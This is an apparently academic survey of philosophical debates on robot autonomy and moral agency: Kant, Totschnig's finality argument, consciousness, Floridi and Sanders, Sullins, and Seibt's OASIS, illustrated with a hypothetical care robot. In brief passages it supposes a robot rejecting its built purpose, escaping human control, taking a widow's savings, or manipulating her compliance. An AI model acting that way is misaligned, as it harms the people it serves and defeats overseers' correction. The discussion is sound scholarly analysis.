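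*What Can A Robot Teach Us about Kantian Ethics?* argues that engineers would have to give a genuine moral agent the possibility of acting immorally, because for Kant the moral law appears as an "ought" only to a being that could disobey it. The paper concludes that we cannot morally want such robots, only ones that simulate moral behaviour. Kant did allow for a will that could never go wrong, which he called holy and attributed to God. God needs no "ought" because he already wills what the law requires. A robot constrained by fixed rules does not have a holy will, because it behaves well whether or not it understands why it should.

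White replies that Kantian dignity comes from making the ends of the whole moral community one's own, and that nothing prevents a machine from doing so. He also thinks Tonkens overlooks conscience. If engineers create the machine in good conscience and let it exist as an end in itself, they do not violate the moral law, and the machine has no cause to loathe itself. White also draws on Laszlo Versenyi, who argued in 1974 that the kind of body a moral agent has doesn't matter. According to Versenyi, people who could further moral ends by making moral robots would neglect a natural gift if they refused, and nobody could will such neglect as a universal law, so making the robots might be a duty.

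Tonkens's third step is the weak one, because of the word "merely". A couple may want a child partly so that someone will take over the farm, and they wrong her only if they then treat her as nothing more than a farmhand. Formosa and Ryan similarly argue that the wrongness of enslaving fully conscious machines is a reason not to mistreat them, but not by itself a reason not to create them, and the same is true of babies. It also doesn't follow that the machine must find its own existence abhorrent, since someone who learns that her parents had her for a selfish reason can condemn the reason without wishing she had never been born.

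Versenyi, however, claims too much. Kant's duty to develop one's talents leaves people some choice about which to develop, so an engineer who could build moral robots is free to take up medicine instead. Some slave owners had a clear conscience, so White's appeal to conscience is not very reassuring either.

White's condition that people let the machine exist as an end in itself would also limit what they could do with it. The widow's family could not own such a robot, return it under guarantee or make it keep reminding people about tablets if it chose to do something else. White accepts that people would have to give it rights. His reply may therefore show that creating a morally autonomous robot is permissible, but Tonkens still has a good argument against selling one. A robot with only operational autonomy would better suit a family that wants a carer it can switch off.

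### Values that came from other people

Some philosophers think no robot could be in this position, because its values come from the people who programmed or trained it. According to Tollon, Deborah Johnson argues that a computer system's behaviour remains tied to the intentions of its designers and users, however independently it runs, while people choose freely how to act. A colleague of the Etzionis told them that a change in a machine's conduct merely reflects outside forces, as when a gust of wind blows a missile off course.

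If the objection is that the robot did not originate its values, the reply to Sison and Redín's point about goals set from outside applies again, because people also get their first values from others. Etzioni and Etzioni accept this and add that people later modify these values as they meet other groups and cultures. If the objection is that outside causes fully explain what a robot does, it applies to people too unless human choices escape such causes. Tollon criticizes Johnson for making the controversial assumption that they do, and for bringing the whole dispute about free will into the debate about machines through her account of autonomy.

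An agent can have a value without making it its own. Harry Frankfurt proposed in 1971 that persons are distinctive in having desires about their own desires. One carer may feel an urge to hurry the widow and wish she did not, while another is patient and glad to be, so she acts on a motive she endorses. To endorse a motive, a robot would need to have motives, represent them to itself, and hold an attitude for or against them that could change what it did. Storing the sentence "I value patience" would not be enough. The robot may not even have motives of the right kind. Dumouchel thinks that each human has a personal stake in what she knows, because she acts from one place in the world, and that present artificial systems have no such stake.

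A manufacturer might be able to train the robot to endorse the goal of getting tablets taken, as well as to pursue it. A sect can similarly raise a child to be obedient and to believe that obedience is good. Requiring the robot or the child to approve of that endorsement would not help, since the manufacturer or the sect could instill that approval too.

Other accounts of autonomy therefore emphasise what an agent can do with her values once she has them. On these accounts, an autonomous person can revise her values for a reason, even one her teachers would not welcome.

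Researchers could look for this ability by training two copies of the care robot with opposite goals, one to get every dose taken and the other never to disturb the widow. Both then learn the same facts about her medicine and her wishes. If each goes on defending its original goal whatever it learns, its approval of that goal probably reflects only its training. If both come to treat the dangerous medicine differently from the harmless one, that is some evidence that they respond to reasons, although they might also agree because of something they shared before this training. Many people would do badly on a test like this, since they keep most of the beliefs they grew up with, though some do leave the sect they were raised in.

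Upbringing also differs from training in who has control afterwards. Parents normally expect their authority to end, and a grown daughter can keep a value that they now regret teaching her. A manufacturer, however, can retrain its robot at any time. The robot might still hold its present values as its own, but it would keep them only as long as the company allowed.

### Whether a machine could choose its own final goals

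A robot that could revise any of its values might eventually reject the purpose people built it for. Many writers on the long-term risks of AI think a fully rational machine would never do this. Totschnig calls their reasoning the finality argument in *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020).

1. A rational agent judges every action by whether it serves the agent's final goal.
2. Giving up that goal would make the agent less likely to achieve it.
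3. So a rational agent never gives up its final goal.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a superintelligent machine whose final goal is to make paper clips and that converts the whole universe into them. One might object that people sometimes change what they live for. Defenders of Bostrom's argument answer that people never had a single final goal, only a mix of instincts and social influences. Totschnig finds this answer plausible in some cases, so he disputes the assumption that an agent's goal is separate from its understanding of the world.

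He argues first that what a goal means to an agent depends on what the agent believes. If all the paper and people are gone, it is doubtful whether an object of the right shape still counts as a paper clip. A care robot whose goal is that the widow "takes her medicine" might at first count any tablet she swallows, and later stop counting tablets somebody had hidden in her porridge, once it understood more about consent.

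Totschnig then argues that a machine with general intelligence would understand what goals are and know that a goal has authority only if some value supports it. It would therefore adopt only goals it found valid. He concludes that people need not fear the paper clip machine, but also that they cannot hope to control a superintelligent servant. Today's machines are not counterexamples, he says, because their understanding is limited to one domain and stays fixed while they operate. That description fits the self-driving car he mentions better than it fits current language models, which can discuss the justification of almost any goal.

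Totschnig calls his argument about validity incontrovertible, but a machine could understand a standard without caring about it. An atheist may know what makes a religious rite valid and feel no obligation to perform it. A machine might know that people expect a value behind every goal and still keep making paper clips. The argument about meaning is more convincing, but a machine that understood its goal better than the people who set it would still be pursuing a goal they gave it. The argument mainly shows that people may be unable to predict what the machine will do with that goal.

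In her reply, *Computational Goals, Values and Decision‑Making*, the computer scientist Louise Dennis (2020) agrees that machines may change their goals, but for more ordinary reasons. She points out that the finality argument assumes an agent that can predict perfectly what its actions will do. No such agent can exist, because a perfect model of the world would have to be as complex as the world. A real machine might therefore change its goal by accident. Engineers also design machines that settle for a good enough action when time is short, or that accept a lower expected score to avoid risk, and such a machine might sometimes change its goal deliberately.

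A machine that changed its goal by accident would not be governing itself, just as a person is not governing herself when a head injury alters her character. More importantly, Dennis questions whether a fixed goal rules out full autonomy. A machine that always aimed to serve humanity could start making paper clips, judge that there were enough, and move on to something more useful. Many people would call it fully autonomous. She adds that if people could specify their values accurately and build them in, a machine might be both fully autonomous and friendly. Human beings can also have fixed goals without being less autonomous, as when a woman has examined her devotion to her children and would never give it up.

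In a research ethics blog post on Totschnig's paper, Segerdahl (2022) has doubts about the whole debate. Totschnig accuses his opponents of imagining future AI on the model of today's machines instead of general human intelligence. Segerdahl asks whether projecting the right human self-image onto AI is a meaningful aim.

Totschnig uses Kant's phrase about giving oneself the law to explain full autonomy, and asks whether a machine's own law would include respect for human beings. For Kant, a will without such respect would not be autonomous. If a care robot stopped reminding the widow about her tablets and decided to take her savings for its own purposes, it would have chosen its own goal, but it would not have moral autonomy.

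## Moral agency with and without a mind

If a care robot took a widow's savings, it would harm her, but it is less clear that it would *wrong* her. A flood can ruin a house without wronging its owner, because a flood is not a moral agent. Many philosophers think a robot isn't one either, because it has no conscious experience. Some of their opponents reply that moral agency doesn't require a mind, and others that it requires a mind but not conscious experience.

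### The argument from consciousness

1. A moral agent must understand right and wrong and be able to act for moral reasons.
2. Only a conscious being can do these things.
3. Robots are not conscious.
4. So robots are not moral agents.

"Conscious" here means phenomenally conscious, or having experiences that feel like something, as pain does. Access consciousness requires only that information be available for reasoning, memory and action. A care robot that detects the widow's crying, records it and chooses its next words accordingly has something like access consciousness, but the argument is about whether her crying feels like anything to the robot.

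The philosopher Kenneth Himma, in *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*, gives reasons for the first two premises. A moral agent must be accountable for what it does, which he thinks requires two capacities. One is free choice, which someone lacks if another person has injected her with a drug that makes her uncontrollably angry. The other is knowledge of right and wrong, which involves having concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible", grasping basic moral principles, noticing which facts make a principle relevant, and applying it correctly in clear cases. Himma thinks it reasonable to suppose that both capacities presuppose consciousness. He adds that praising or censuring a being makes sense only if it can feel something like pride or shame.

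Himma's list gives little support to the second premise, because software could plausibly have several of the abilities on it. One of his clear cases is seeing that the rule against murder forbids setting fire to a person, and a language model can generate that answer. The point about pride and shame is more persuasive, though people also criticise each other to point out mistakes, and someone can correct a mistake without feeling ashamed of it.

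Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, makes the second premise more specific. She argues that moral agency requires sentience, meaning at least the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. When people consider doing something, they imagine how it would affect others, and they flinch or smile at the thought because they know what pain and happiness are like. Like David Hume, Véliz holds that beliefs alone cannot motivate anyone to act morally. A machine could at most store a list of "values" with numerical weights. Like Sison and Redín, she thinks that only a being with feelings can value anything, and so act for moral reasons. She rejects Moor's distinction between explicit and full ethical agents because she thinks only a sentient being could identify ethical problems and respond adequately to them.

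Deborah Johnson also argues that computers are not moral agents, but she bases her argument on freedom. She claims that they have no mental states, and that even if we credited them with some, they would lack the intending to act that comes from an agent's freedom. She still calls them moral entities, unlike floods, because people design and deploy them for a purpose. Her argument doesn't explicitly rely on consciousness, although *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler, 2025) lists her among the sceptics who seem to presuppose it. Johnson and Powers observe that the debate has generally assumed that a moral agent is an individual acting from a first-person point of view. On Johnson's account, a robot that felt pain but had no freedom would presumably still not be a moral agent.

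The third premise is hard to prove. Véliz admits she cannot show beyond all doubt that algorithms feel nothing, but says she cannot show this about rocks either. She thinks the burden of proof is on anyone who claims that algorithms are sentient. She also thinks a sentient machine would probably need a body similar to ours. If engineers built a sentient machine, her argument would not exclude it from moral agency.

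### Floridi and Sanders on mindless morality

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) reject the first premise. They argue that there is an important use for a concept of moral agent that does not require free will, mental states or responsibility.

Their theory starts from what they call a *level of abstraction*, which is the set of features, or observables, that someone chooses to describe a system by. The widow might describe her robot by the time of day and by whether it is silent, reminding her or sending a message. Its engineer might describe it by its code and stored numbers. For Floridi and Sanders, nothing is an agent in itself. It is an agent at a given level of abstraction if it meets three criteria there:

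- *Interactivity*: it changes its state in response to a stimulus. When the widow says no, the robot stops reminding her and falls silent.
- *Autonomy*: it can change its state without a stimulus, as the robot does when its clock reaches eight.
- *Adaptability*: it can change the rules by which its state changes. After five refusals at eight, the robot starts to remind her at nine.

The robot is therefore an agent at the widow's level. But suppose the engineer can see a rule in the code that moves the reminder an hour later after every five refusals. At his level, the rules have not changed, and they produce the nine o'clock reminder. The robot is not adaptable at that level, so it is not an agent there. The engineer's description doesn't necessarily count for more because he knows more. A complete description of the widow's brain might also contain only fixed rules, and nobody would conclude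 from this that she had stopped being an agent.

An agent is a *moral* agent if it can perform actions that do good or evil. Floridi and Sanders propose using a threshold on the observables to decide which it has done. The agent is morally good if all its actions respect the threshold, and morally evil if any action violates it. They think this works particularly well for software whose observables are numbers.

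Suppose, for example, that the widow's medicine is dangerous to miss. Let *r* be the number of times the robot repeats its reminder after a refusal, and *h* the number of hours before it reports the missed dose. The robot respects the threshold on any evening when *r* + 2*h* is at most 4. (These numbers are invented.)

| Evening | Repeated reminders (*r*) | Hours before reporting (*h*) | *r* + 2*h* | Respects the threshold? |
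|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | Yes |
| Tuesday | 0 | 1.5 | 3 | Yes |
| Wednesday | 3 | 1 | 5 | No |

The robot counts as good until Tuesday and as evil from Wednesday, however well it behaves afterwards. Few human carers would pass such a test for long. Allowing a small proportion of violations would soften it, but somebody would still have to choose the formula, the limit and the observables. With a limit of 5, the robot's behaviour on Wednesday would have been acceptable. The formula doesn't measure tone of voice, so a robot that frightened the widow into taking her tablet straight after she refused would score a perfect 0. The threshold only encodes moral judgements that people have already made, as the scores in the Andersons' medication system did.

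Floridi and Sanders also separate accountability from responsibility. According to Véliz, they hold that an agent is accountable for a good or evil action if it is the source of that action, and responsible only if it also has the right intentional states. "Accountable" normally means having to answer to other people. Their distinction allows the widow's family to identify the robot as the source of her distress, and to correct or remove it, without first deciding whether it meant any harm.

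Véliz objects that morality is essentially about evaluation, so anyone we can identify as a moral agent must also be someone we can evaluate as responsible. But Floridi and Sanders do evaluate agents, since they call some of them evil, and only decline to infer responsibility from this. Similarly, when a two-year-old bites her brother, her parents know that she did it and that it was bad, and they act on both facts without blaming her as they would an adult.

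Most people would say that the two-year-old is not yet a moral agent, however, and this points to a more serious problem with the theory. A spam filter that updates itself every night and learns which messages to block meets all three criteria. If it blocks a letter from a hospital, it does harm, so it is a moral agent in Floridi and Sanders's sense. They accept that widening the class of moral agents is the main drawback of their approach, and they are willing to include animals and organisations too. Formosa and Ryan adapt the three criteria in a way that would exclude most spam filters. Their artificial moral agent has to make ethical judgements without real-time human input and act on them in novel situations. But this brings back the question of what it takes to make an ethical judgement, which Floridi and Sanders had hoped to avoid.

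### Sullins's three conditions

Sullins builds on Floridi and Sanders's theory but requires more of a moral agent. *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?* (Sullins, 2006) argues that a robot does not have to be a person to be a moral agent. In a later revision of the paper, Sullins compares robots to guide dogs, which he regards as a kind of technology because people have bred and trained them for human purposes. When a dog guides a blind person well, people praise both the dog and its trainer, although nobody thinks the dog is a person.

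He considers a robot a moral agent if, at a reasonable level of abstraction, it is significantly autonomous, its behaviour is intentional, and it is in a position of responsibility. He deliberately keeps each condition weak.

*Autonomy* means only operational autonomy, so the condition excludes a robot while another agent or user is directly controlling it. If the daughter took over the care robot from her phone and spoke to her mother through its loudspeaker, the robot would not be a moral agent during the call, but it would meet the autonomy condition for the rest of the evening.

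Sullins doesn't require free will for moral agency. He discusses Bringsjord's experiment with PERI, a robot that either holds on to a globe or drops it, where dropping it represents doing something wrong. Bringsjord argues that PERI is not a moral agent because its program determines what it does, and adding a random element would make its choice random rather than free. Sullins replies that human choices have outside causes too, so people might also fail such a test.

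A robot can have *intentionality* without real intentions if its behaviour is so complex that people have to explain it by some disposition or "intention" to do good or harm. The philosopher Daniel Dennett requires much more. He thinks a machine like HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, could be guilty of murder, but only if it had beliefs about its own beliefs and desires about its own desires.

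Suppose the care robot puts off its reminder, lowers its voice and asks the widow about her husband. The best explanation a nurse can find might be that the robot is trying to spare the widow's feelings. Its engineer might explain the same behaviour by a rule that the word "anniversary" triggers. Sullins says that the relevant level is the one at which the agents involved interact, which favours the nurse's explanation. But if the engineer then shows the nurse the rule, she no longer needs to refer to intentions to explain the behaviour. The robot would seem to lose its moral agency because the nurse had learned something, even though the robot had not changed.

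*Responsibility* requires behavior that makes sense only if we assume that the robot has a responsibility to some other moral agent. Sullins's example is a robot that cares for elderly people. It meets the condition if we can explain what it does only by ascribing to it a belief that it has a duty to its patients, even if that belief is merely apparent. The widow's robot would not meet the condition by reporting refusals as instructed, but it might if it noticed that she had stopped eating and kept raising this with the daughter, although nobody had told it to watch her meals.

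Sullins says that such a robot would have to understand its role in the health care system, and that no available robot can. He weakens "intention" and "belief", but "understand" is difficult to weaken in the same way, because a robot that only seemed to understand its role might fail as soon as something unusual happened. He adds that less capable robots may still deserve some moral consideration, so people would need a good reason to destroy them. Elsewhere in the paper, he says that even today's modest robots can be moral agents "of a sort" at some levels of abstraction, so he seems to think that moral agency comes in degrees.

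A robot that fully met the conditions would have moral rights as well as responsibilities. This is hard to accept if its intentions and beliefs are only apparent. The family might have good reasons to keep such a robot, but it is not clear that replacing it would wrong anyone.

### Moral agency without feelings

The philosopher Semler thinks Floridi and Sanders, like Sullins, revise the concept of moral agency. She keeps the demanding concept, on which a moral agent can act for moral reasons and be morally responsible for its actions. She accepts the first premise but denies the second, arguing that a being without phenomenal consciousness could have all four of the capacities she considers.

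The first is *action*, which requires beliefs, desires and intentions. Someone can believe that Switzerland is a country without the belief feeling like anything. A teacher can also want a marker to write on the whiteboard without feeling any longing for it, though desires may seem to need feelings more than beliefs do. On a popular view of desire, to want the marker is to be in a state that combines with her beliefs in a certain way to produce action.

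The second capacity is having *moral concepts*, including morally relevant concepts such as pain. A being that had never felt pain would lack part of the concept. But it could know that those who feel pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain affects what people do. Semler thinks this would be enough for it to know its obligations.

The third is *responsiveness to moral reasons*. An agent has to notice which features of a situation matter morally, treat them as reasons for or against acting, and be able to decide differently when the reasons differ. The care robot would notice that the widow seemed to be crying, count this against repeating the reminder, and repeat it if the crying turned out to come from the television. People often notice such things through their feelings, but Semler argues that how an agent gets the information doesn't matter.

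The fourth is *moral understanding*. Semler follows the philosopher Alison Hills, who holds that someone who understands why an action is wrong can follow and give explanations, and can draw the right conclusion about similar cases. If the robot understands why it should not tell the widow that her husband would have wanted her to take the tablet, it should be able to explain why, and also to work out that it should not invent a message from her doctor.

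### Moral zombies

Véliz would deny that such a robot understands anything about morality. She imagines a moral zombie, which acts just as a human moral agent does but feels nothing. A woman tells the zombie that it is standing on her foot and hurting her, and it steps off. Véliz doubts that the zombie is responding to the reason the woman gave, because it has never felt pain.

Semler uses a zombie to argue for the opposite conclusion. Her zombie has harmed somebody, knows that this was wrong, can explain why, and might offer to compensate the victim. She sees no reason why its inability to feel what the victim feels should stop us from holding it morally responsible.

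Véliz holds that people can understand a pain they have never felt, as long as they have some sense of what pleasure and pain are like. Someone who has never given birth, for example, can empathise with a woman in labour. Semler asks how so little experience could make this understanding possible. A person who has been sad doesn't therefore know what depression is like, and a depressed friend could reasonably object if she claimed to. People can also understand why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, although they have no idea how its suffering feels. Semler infers that much of our moral understanding must come from something other than our own experience.

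Véliz could answer that feeling pain once teaches someone what kind of thing pain is, and that they can then learn about other pains from descriptions. Similarly, someone who has seen a few colours can understand a description of a shade they have never seen. A zombie would have no such experience to start from. This would explain why a little experience might matter so much, but it would not show that a zombie understands too little to be responsible.

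Semler's examples can't refute this answer, because everyone in them feels something. She admits this and calls her claim to some extent speculative. The same problem affects her argument about action. The teacher's wish for a marker has no particular feel, but the teacher does enjoy some things and mind others. Perhaps her wish counts as a desire only because she has those feelings.

Psychopaths don't settle the dispute either. Véliz points out that they can be highly intelligent and discuss moral arguments, yet feel no guilt or sympathy. She agrees with those who deny that they are full moral agents. Semler replies that they may be bad moral agents, or that some other deficit, such as poor rational self-control, may explain their behaviour. In any case, psychopaths can feel pleasure and pain, so they aren't evidence of what a being with no feelings would be like.

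Véliz also argues that an algorithm can only follow substitutes for moral reasons. A programmer might tell it not to make people cry, a rule that usually prevents suffering but gives the wrong answer when a child needs a vaccination. This is a good objection to such programs, but it doesn't count against a moral zombie, which by definition would vaccinate the child just as we would. Véliz therefore makes two claims. One is that machines without feelings will behave worse than people, which researchers can test. The other is that they would not be moral agents even if they behaved equally well, a claim that no test of their behaviour could confirm or refute.

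Semler says she has at least shifted the burden of proof to those who think consciousness is necessary for moral agency. She doesn't expect to convince anyone who thinks responsibility depends mainly on emotions. She doesn't claim that any existing machine is a moral agent, and says cash machines and simple chatbots are not. If only conscious beings can be moral patients, a robot of the kind she describes could wrong the widow, but the widow could never wrong the robot. A newborn baby is the reverse case, since people can wrong it but it can't wrong them.

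### Companies as moral agents

Companies might seem to be moral agents of this kind already. If the care robot's manufacturer hid complaints from its customers, people would say the company had deceived them. Some philosophers, including Christian List and Philip Pettit, hold that companies are moral agents but do not think companies feel anything.

Semler mentions this view but doesn't rely on it. A company is not conscious as a group, but a defender of the second premise could still say that it is a moral agent only because conscious people run it. Semler wants to allow for agents that contain no consciousness at all, and a company isn't one.

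The comparison with groups may even weaken the case for holding robots responsible. In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä adapt arguments about group responsibility to robots and draw on Alfred Mele's view that an agent's autonomy depends on its history as well as its present abilities. They argue that even a robot with all the capacities that moral agency usually requires would lack autonomy, and therefore responsibility, because it was engineered. Founders also design companies and write down their purposes, so someone who accepts this argument and still wants to hold companies responsible has to find a relevant difference. One might be that a company's members can later change its purposes themselves, whereas a robot's purposes usually change only if its makers change them.

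### The objection about blame

Véliz's more important worry about calling algorithms moral agents is practical. If people blame the algorithm, those who designed, commissioned and supervised it may escape blame, and others will have less reason to be careful. She gives the example of algorithms that find customers for expensive, low-quality colleges in the United States. They target people in the poorest areas who have clicked on advertisements for payday loans. A student who discovered that her diploma was worthless would not ask the algorithm for compensation. Véliz adds that punishing a robot would only be for show, since a robot that doesn't value freedom loses nothing by being locked up.

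This objection can't show that robots aren't moral agents, because a belief can be true and still have bad effects. Véliz would reply that we ask who is a moral agent mainly for practical reasons, so the effects matter. But blaming one agent does not generally excuse the others. If a manager orders a nurse to skip a safety check, the nurse's moral agency doesn't make the manager less to blame.

Sullins holds that programmers, builders, marketers, users and robots can all share in moral agency. He expects partly capable machines to come first, especially in police work and war, and recommends treating them as we treat guard dogs. In his view, the most significant moral question is then whether to own and use them, and most of the praise or blame belongs to their owners and operators. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has complained that Sullins's position makes assigning responsibility unnecessarily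 complicated. Arkin has a point, because a manufacturer's lawyers could argue for years about how much blame the robot deserves. The law could avoid this by making owners or manufacturers pay full compensation whatever the robot's share of the blame.

Floridi and Sanders's distinction offers another reply, because on their theory a robot can be accountable for a harm while people keep all the responsibility. Much would then depend on whether the public understood the distinction, since a company that called its robot "accountable" for a death would probably hope people took this to mean that the company was not responsible. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) asks whether an agent that changes its own programming could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for it. Suppose the care robot gradually moves its reminder to midnight because the widow refuses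 at every earlier hour. The designer may not have foreseen this, but she let the robot change the time and could have set a limit, and she remains responsible for that.

The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* challenges the claim that punishing robots makes no sense, using the example of a military robot that commits a war crime. Engineers have good reason to make such robots sensitive to moral considerations and responsive to criticism and blame, and the essay suggests that this will one day be possible without giving them the capacity for pain. If blame changed how the robot behaved, blaming it would serve a purpose. But its makers could presumably achieve the same change by retraining it, and the victims' families might want somebody to be sorry. An army might also prefer punishing a robot to putting an officer on trial, as Véliz fears.

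Denying that the robot is a moral agent doesn't always settle whom to blame either. Suppose the care robot has learned from thousands of conversations that people comply when it mentions someone they have lost. No engineer intended this, the nurse followed the manual, and the daughter chose the recommended settings. All are moral agents, but none has obviously done wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* distinguishes finding out who was at fault from deciding in advance who has which duties. The second would help here. The manufacturer might have to review a sample of conversations every week, and the nurse might have to visit after three refusals. If either failed to do so, people would know whom to blame, whether or not the robot was a moral agent.

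### Asking what roles machines should have

In 2020, the philosophers Dorna Behdadi and Christian Munthe proposed that we stop asking whether machines are really moral agents and ask instead which roles they should have in practices that normally assume the participants are moral agents. Véliz finds this unsatisfying because she thinks the original question already has practical consequences. If machines are not moral agents, somebody else must take responsibility for what they do. If they are, we should presumably sue them, imprison them when they break the law, and give them rights.

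However, people can adopt some of these practices without the others. The widow's family could let the robot keep the record of her refusals, as a nurse would, if the record was accurate. They could let it decide when to ask again but give it no control over her savings. They can make each of these decisions without knowing whether the robot is conscious.

Other decisions do seem to depend on what the robot is like. If it apologised for upsetting the widow, whether she should forgive it would depend partly on whether it could be sorry. So the older question would remain under Behdadi and Munthe's proposal, but only for the practices where the answer matters.

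Semler makes a similar point about robot judges. Someone who argues that robots should not sentence criminals because they are not conscious, and therefore not moral agents, has to explain what consciousness contributes to sentencing. They might say that a judge should know what it is like to be afraid or lonely before sending anyone to prison. That requirement is plausible for a judge, but it would be strange for deciding whether to repeat a reminder at nine o'clock.

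## Simulated and attributed agency

When a care robot apologises for upsetting a widow, it does some of what a person does in apologising, and it may seem sorry to her. Each of these facts suggests a weaker concept of agency that can be applied without first settling whether the robot has a mind. Johanna Seibt, a philosopher at Aarhus University, asks how much of a social act a robot carries out, while Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology, asks how the robot appears to the people who deal with it.

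### Whether people only pretend

Roboticists often describe their goal with the words "as if". Cynthia Breazeal, who built the robot Kismet, wrote in 2002 of people treating such a machine "as if it were a person" and eventually like a friend. In a chapter of Hakli and Seibt's *Sociality and Normativity for Robots*, Seibt rejects one possible reading of this phrase, that people are pretending, like a child who says that her stick is a horse.

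She points out that the stick does nothing in the child's game, whereas a robot responds to a greeting with something like a greeting. People might still be acting out a fiction together with the robot. Seibt argues against this roughly as follows.

1. To treat something as a person is to take on commitments towards it, not just to describe its features.
2. Somebody either takes on a commitment or doesn't. If she only pretends to promise, she has not promised.
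3. So nobody can treat a robot as a person in a merely fictional way.

When an actor playing Romeo promises Juliet that he will return, Seibt holds that the promise is Romeo's and that the actor has committed himself only to playing the part. The actor is therefore not the counterexample he seems to be. She concludes in her glossary entry *Robophilosophy* that the "as if" applies to the robot, which simulates a social action towards the human being. The human being is not pretending to perform one towards the robot.

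Suppose the widow tells the robot, "I promise I'll take it at nine." If Seibt is right, she cannot have half promised, but the argument doesn't settle whether she has promised at all. If she said it with a wink to amuse her daughter, "pretending" describes the scene quite well, but if she feels at nine that she ought to keep her word, she was in earnest. The argument therefore allows that she may be pretending on some evenings, and only observation can show how often people mean what they say to robots. Some clearly do. Seibt's lecture in Bielefeld University's *How social should AI be?* (2024) includes a picture from an experiment by Peter Kahn in which a boy, whatever he believed about the robot, had just told a real lie to a human being to protect it.

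Seibt thinks this changes the ethical debate. Critics who assume that people are pretending object that robots draw people into inauthentic relationships. If the widow's thanks are sincere, the critics should instead ask what the robot fails to do in return.

### Five degrees of simulation

Seibt defines simulation as a similarity in structure between two processes. Vestergaard, Damholdt and Seibt (2022), in *Reconfiguring RD&D processes*, list five degrees of it: approximating, displaying, mimicking, imitating and functionally replicating. The formal definitions compare the component processes of two systems, but the ordinary meanings of the words give a rough idea of the scale. Applied to a smile, they might come out like this:

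- *Approximating*: a light on the robot turns a warmer colour when someone comes in.
- *Displaying*: a curved line appears on its screen, and people recognise it as a sign of smiling.
- *Mimicking*: a rubber face goes through the outward movements of a smile.
- *Imitating*: the face also copies how a smile comes about, with small motors pulling the cheeks and eyelids as muscles would.
- *Functionally replicating*: the robot does everything that a smile does, using different materials. How much this requires depends on whether a smile only reassures other people or also has to express pleasure.

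A robot can also *realise* a process fully, which means that it actually does the thing, as when it stops in the corridor to let the widow pass.

Most social acts have several parts, and a robot may realise one part while barely approximating another. Seibt therefore describes an act by listing its parts and the form each one takes. This is central to her framework OASIS, the Ontology of Asymmetric Social Interactions. The interactions are asymmetric because the partners need not have the same abilities. On this view, being social is a matter of degree, so an exchange with a robot can count as social even if the robot doesn't match a human in every respect.

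### Comforting the widow, part by part

A good carer might comfort a widow on the anniversary of her husband's death by doing the six things in the table. The robot is hypothetical, and another observer could divide the act into different parts or rate the parts differently.

| Part of the act | What the carer does | What the robot does | Likely form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coming close | Sits down beside her | Rolls up and stops at a comfortable distance | Realised |
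| Noticing | Sees that she has gone quiet | Detects the silence and stops talking | Functionally replicated |
| Understanding | Grasps what the loss means to her | Classifies her mood as grief and generates a description of the situation | Disputed |
| Feeling sympathy | Is sad for her | Lowers its voice and the eyes on its screen | Displayed |
| Saying something kind | Says that she must miss him | Says the same words | Mimicked |
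| Leaving the tablets for later | Puts them aside for an hour | Postpones its reminder for an hour | Realised |

Each of the six parts can take any of six forms (the five degrees and full realisation), so this one act has 6⁶, or 46,656, possible profiles. Two robot models that are both advertised as comforting people could have very different profiles.

Some ratings depend on how one describes the part. The robot only mimics a condolence if condolences have to express sorrow, but it comes much closer to offering one if they are a courtesy, like holding a door open. The third row is harder to rate. Someone who thinks understanding consists in drawing the right conclusions might call it functionally replicated, provided the robot also noticed when the widow announced the same anniversary twice in one week. Véliz, who holds that moral understanding requires feeling, would probably call it a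 display. The table doesn't resolve that disagreement but confines it to a few rows, and the two sides can agree about the tablets.

OASIS also ranks the abilities that an act requires on ten levels, from biological mechanisms of coordination to conscious planning by partners who recognise each other. Vestergaard and colleagues claim that, with current technology, the higher an action's level, the lower the degree to which robots simulate it. A robot might realise the unconscious adjustments of distance that people make when greeting each other, yet only simulate intentional speech. The table fits this pattern fairly well. Language models fit it less well than the robots of 2022 did, because conversation is a high-level ability and a model can now do much of what a speaker does. One could save the pattern by insisting that a speaker must mean what she says, but that would reopen the disagreement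 about understanding.

A third element of OASIS is points of view. Each of the two partners has a conception of what she is doing, of how the other will see it, and of how an onlooker would describe it. An actual observer adds a seventh description. The robot's three conceptions are its makers', built into its design. Suppose they made it use gentle words because sad people then take their tablets sooner. The widow would say that the robot comforted her that evening, while the makers would say that it got her to comply. OASIS includes both descriptions and treats neither as the whole truth, so the conflict between them is hard to hide.

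The framework can show exactly where a robot falls short of a carer, but not which shortfalls matter morally. For example, a mere display of sympathy might be harmless on most evenings but offensive after a funeral. Vestergaard and colleagues take their moral guidance from a separate rule, the Non-Replacement Maxim, which does not depend on the five degrees. Under this rule, social robots may do only what humans should do but cannot. The daughter can telephone her widowed mother on the anniversary, so the robot should not take over the call. But the robot may sit with the widow at three in the morning if nobody else can.

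### Sociomorphing and depiction

Researchers usually explain people's friendliness towards robots as anthropomorphism, the projection of human thoughts and feelings onto things that lack them. Seibt and her colleagues think people often do something else, which they call *sociomorphing*. In *Carving Up Participation*, Zebrowski and McGraw (2022) describe it as directly perceiving real, non-human social capacities. They repeat Seibt's example of a person who can undress in front of a dog without shame, treating it as company but not as a person. Similarly, the widow might wait for the robot's light to come on before she speaks because she has learned how it takes turns.

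The idea came from a mismatch in experimental results. Seibt's group used questionnaires to measure how much people anthropomorphise and which capacities they ascribe to robots, and also observed them with a robot. People who seemed little inclined to anthropomorphise still followed the routine of a social encounter. In interviews they sounded unsure of themselves. One had to "adjust to talking to it", and another asked, "Will it think about it if I don't greet it".

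The second remark fits the theory poorly, because somebody who wonders whether a robot will think about a slight is close to anthropomorphising it. People with low scores may also have been polite out of habit or a wish to cooperate with the experimenters. Vestergaard and colleagues themselves treat the link between forms of sociomorphing and the kinds of sociality people experience as a hypothesis for further experiments. Seibt adds in her lecture that nobody knows whether people will keep accepting robots as social partners once the novelty has gone.

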